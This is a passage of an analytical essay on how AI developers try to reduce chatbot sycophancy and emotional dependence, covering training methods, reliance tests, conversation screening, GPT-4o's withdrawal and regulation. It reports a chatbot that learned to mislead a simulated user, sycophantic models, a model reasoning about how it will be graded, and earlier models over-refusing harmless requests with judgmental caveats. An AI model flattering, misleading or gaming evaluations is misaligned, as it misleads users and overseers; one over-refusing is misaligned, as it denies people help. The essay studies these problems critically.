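Another option is to replace some human ratings with AI feedback, in which a model compares answers using written principles. Liang and colleagues cite research in which training on a model's feedback gave results similar to training on people's. Developers could therefore use AI feedback to save money, but the similar results give them less reason to expect it to avoid human biases.

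Their own experiment gives another reason for caution, because the chatbot learned to mislead people from the immediate ratings of a "user" that was itself a language model. That model was imitating a customer's preferences rather than applying written principles, so the result isn't direct evidence against using such principles. But it shows that replacing a human judge with a model isn't enough if the model has only the information the customer had.

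Principles can improve on this by specifying what the judge should look for. A rule against praising weak work removes a reward for flattery if the judge can recognise weak work. A badly written rule can add such a reward. For example, Claude's rubric for social harmony in Meta's experiment discouraged "contentious corrections" even when the user was wrong. The judge may also have its own bias towards flattery, as three language models did in an earlier test.

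Some of the bias therefore disappears, and the rest moves to the people who write the principles and the model that interprets them. This is still an improvement in one respect, because outsiders can read a published principle and object to it, while a bias spread over a million thumbs-up ratings is hard even for the developer to find. But the company also gains more power to decide what is good for its users, which leads to the charge of paternalism.

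The results of this approach are hard to isolate in current products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes teaching the model the principles of the Model Spec through many varied examples of how they apply in real situations. OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the company also changed the pretraining data and the grading used in reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be credited to the principles alone.

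### Training against sycophancy

OpenAI's first repair to GPT-4o was to change the model's instructions. These are easy to edit but have less effect than further training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company therefore had the model respond to conversations like those in real use, scored the responses for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal. The training included examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025). This method resembles the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed, but it covers sycophancy more broadly.

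By OpenAI's own measurements, this worked well. According to the system card, 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies to prompts chosen to draw out sycophancy were sycophantic, compared with 5.2% for the main GPT-5 model and 4.0% for the version that reasons before answering. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

OpenAI compared the model with the most recent GPT-4o, not the April version it had withdrawn, so an unusually bad baseline doesn't explain the gain. A more serious worry is that OpenAI trained the model on a sycophancy score and then tested it for sycophancy. If both used similar grading, any kind of flattery the grader missed would have survived training and gone unnoticed in the test. The system card doesn't explain what gives a reply a high score.

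OpenAI also continued to use people's preferences in at least one part of GPT-5. In ChatGPT, a program called a router chose which version of the model would answer each message, and OpenAI trained it partly on how often people preferred its responses. This is less directly connected to flattery than rewarding the wording of a reply, but it could still favour whichever version people found more agreeable.

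Anthropic found that Claude was especially sycophantic about relationships and used the findings to train later models. Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* reports the company's claim that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and that Opus 4.8 improved further. Google said in April 2026 that it had trained its Gemini models not to reinforce false beliefs.

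These are all developers' claims about their own products, and outside evidence is harder to match to a particular model. The 11 models in Cheng and colleagues' *Science* study included GPT-5, according to Hindustan Times, but the study's headline figure is an average over all 11. In Meta's test of user descriptions, Claude 4.6 Opus hardly became more agreeable, while the older GPT-4o Mini changed the most. This suggests some newer models are less affected by at least one cause of sycophancy, although two models from different companies aren't enough to establish a trend.

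Cheng doubts that training can remove sycophancy altogether. She told the newspaper that a model has "no idea which parts of a prompt are wrong" and has to accept the user's framing. This is slightly overstated, since a model can detect that a prompt gives only one side of a quarrel and point that out. But training can't enable it to determine whether the man's brother really borrowed the money.

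### Tests for emotional reliance

When it released GPT-5, OpenAI said it was still working on reliable ways to measure emotional dependency. It updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test of whether replies broke the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. The August model gave acceptable replies in 50.7% of cases and the October model in 97.6%.

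Part of the jump comes from how OpenAI built the test. It chose situations that its existing models were handling badly, so the August model was bound to score low. The result shows that OpenAI largely fixed the failures it had identified. It can't show how much the update reduced dependence among ChatGPT's users, because the test grades the model's replies and doesn't track users.

OpenAI later added a harder test in which another model plays a difficult user and adapts to each reply over a long conversation. This is closer to how reliance might develop. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card from August of that year, reports that 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages were acceptable on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI calls the two "largely comparable". The share of unacceptable messages rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, or to about three and a half times the earlier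 level, although the difference could be due to chance.

On self-harm, the share of acceptable messages in the same test fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI did not see more undesirable responses on either subject when it tried the model on real users, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The card has no section on sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether the gains of 2025 lasted.

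A month later, OpenAI reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. Under OpenAI's rules, Astra should also not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it. OpenAI trained the model to avoid romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18, and not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. The newest model therefore appears to be an improvement, but its predecessor's results show that a later release isn't always safer.

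Good scores on such tests may also overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes reasons about how it will be graded, and it warns readers to consider this when interpreting its alignment tests. The warning concerns other parts of the card, but a model that recognised that a lonely user was simulated could behave more carefully than it would with a real one.

Clinicians still see dependence on chatbots. Hindustan Times reports that in an April survey of more than 1,200 psychologists by the American Psychological Association, 36% said patients had become dependent on a chatbot and 15% said patients had developed distorted thinking or delusions. These are percentages of psychologists, not patients, and a psychologist may have answered yes because of a single patient. Many psychologists also said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy ways of coping. The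 survey doesn't separate recent models from older ones or from companion apps.

### Screening conversations as they happen

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a second model check the conversation. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests this. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment, such as a viewer's feeling of friendship with a television presenter. In the test, Claude Opus 4.1 read the whole conversation so far after every message from the user or the chatbot, and judged five times whether such a relationship was present.

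The researchers used 30 invented conversations, ten of each kind, and compared three rules for when to step in.

| Rule | Parasocial conversations stopped | Merely sycophantic conversations stopped | Ordinary conversations stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five judgements say yes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three say yes | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one says yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

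Requiring all five judgements to agree produced no errors and usually caught the problem within the first few messages. But 20 harmless conversations are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A rule that wrongly stopped 14% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of stopping none in a sample of 20. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, even a rate far below 14% would interrupt a great many people.

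Claude also wrote the conversations that it later judged, which probably made the signs of attachment easy for it to spot. Real attachment may develop over months and look unremarkable on any given day. The checking also uses about ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as an ordinary chatbot, though the researchers suggest that smaller models might do it more cheaply.

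Stopping the conversation may not be kind either. The screen flagged one invented user's first message, which included "You're the only source I trust now," before the chatbot had done anything wrong. Someone who trusts nobody else may take a blocked conversation badly. The researchers mention rewriting the reply instead of blocking it, but they tested neither on people.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

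When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can sometimes make users less satisfied, but said that other improvements had made up for this. Many users disagreed, and people who had grown used to GPT-4o complained that the new model was cold and its answers were short. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o and several other models in ChatGPT. Just over 24 hours after announcing that it would remove the older models, OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back (Tangermann, *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*).

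OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model would now use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often, and that the company's internal tests showed no increase in flattery. Whether Tangermann's headline is fair depends on what counts as sycophancy. Calling an ordinary question good is unearned praise and so mildly sycophantic, but it is far less harmful than telling someone they were right to stop speaking to their brother. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the AI's verdict changed people's minds, while its warm tone made no significant difference.

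GPT-4o remained available to some users for another six months. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that OpenAI ended ChatGPT access to it and four other models on 13 February. By then GPT-4o was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions, and it still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model.

The protests can support either side. A defender of user choice can say that adults lost a product they valued because the company thought it knew better. A critic can reply that people who are dependent on something also protest when they lose it, so their distress is a reason to worry about the product. Both could be right about different people. Some users had probably built working habits around GPT-4o and didn't want to change them, while others missed something closer to a friend.

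The protests also don't show how much harm the withdrawal did. The closest evidence comes from Replika, whose users wrote sadder posts after the company removed erotic role-play. Grief of this kind harms the people whom the change is partly meant to protect. A developer could reduce it by giving long notice and letting people export their conversations. But keeping a model available indefinitely would expose new users to the same attachment.

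### Validation that people knowingly want

Some people enjoy flattery without being fooled by it. TechRadar's *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'* is based on interviews with people who like their chatbot's encouragement. Claire (all names are changed) finds ChatGPT "sycophantic to the point of being untrustworthy" but enjoys the praise. Nadia had to revise for an exam three weeks after her father died, and says Claude gave her the right mixture of grief counselling and exam preparation. A less warm model would probably not have served her better.

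Other users seem less aware of what they are getting. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) quotes a respondent to a 2026 survey who values AI for "self-validation" and for "giving objective feedback" that helps them trust their own intuition. Unlike Claire, who discounts the praise because she knows where it comes from, this person treats it as independent confirmation. If the chatbot agrees with everyone, they have been misled about what they value most.

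Everyone in the TechRadar article who had relied heavily on a chatbot during a difficult period eventually found its support hollow. Abbey, who used ChatGPT to cope with a difficult manager, lost faith in it when she pasted in a conversation and it mistakenly took the manager's side. Luca began to feel "love bombed" and turned down the encouragement in his settings. The journalist interviewed only a handful of people, and someone still deeply attached to a chatbot might describe it differently. But their accounts fit the month-long trial in which warm models became less appealing over time.

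Luca's solution suggests letting people choose the tone as a compromise. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced four optional personalities, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and said that each met its internal standard for sycophancy. A user can then have a gentle listener that still disagrees with them. This respects Claire's wishes better than giving everyone the same tone, but it won't satisfy someone who wants agreement. It also helps only people who know they need to change the setting. The survey respondent has no reason to change it, because the feedback already seems objective.

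### Do newer models manage people instead of listening?

Some users complain that chatbots have become too careful and respond to sadness with advice to seek help when the person wanted to be heard. The tests described above could encourage this. OpenAI's measure of emotional reliance counts the messages that don't break its rules, so a model that answered every sad message with a helpline number might get a perfect score. A developer who trained hard for that score would repeat the mistake of optimizing too hard for an imperfect measure.

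OpenAI tests for some signs of overcorrection. It found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats". This implies that the earlier models did both more often than OpenAI wanted. It also suggests that overcorrection is partly avoidable, since Astra improved on safety at the same time. However, a reply without caveats can still feel dismissive, and in these tests OpenAI doesn't ask users whether they felt listened to.

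User ratings would be a natural way to find out, but they bring back the problem developers were trying to solve. A low rating after a conversation about the brother could mean that the model lectured the man, or that it told him something useful he didn't want to hear. Asking him again a month later would help distinguish the two. So would replacing the single thumbs-up or thumbs-down with specific questions, such as whether the model understood his situation.

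Some features that make chatbots attractive may be commercially harder to change than flattery. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Hindustan Times that chatbots seem human partly because they use the first person and ask follow-up questions, and that companies will keep such features as long as they profit from engagement. Follow-up questions can also help users, since a model that asks a user what their brother said is less likely to judge him unfairly. Developers would have to find out which questions improve the advice and which only prolong the conversation.

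### Legal limits

Several governments now regulate manipulation or dependence, but their rules cover different things. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that distort people's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. That could cover a companion app built to pressure lonely people into spending money, but it is harder to apply to flattery that a model learned from ratings without anyone intending it. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours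 to take a break. China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, address dependence most directly. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from designing services to replace social contact or induce dependence, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. A time limit is easy to enforce, but it doesn't distinguish between uses such as exam revision and flattery.
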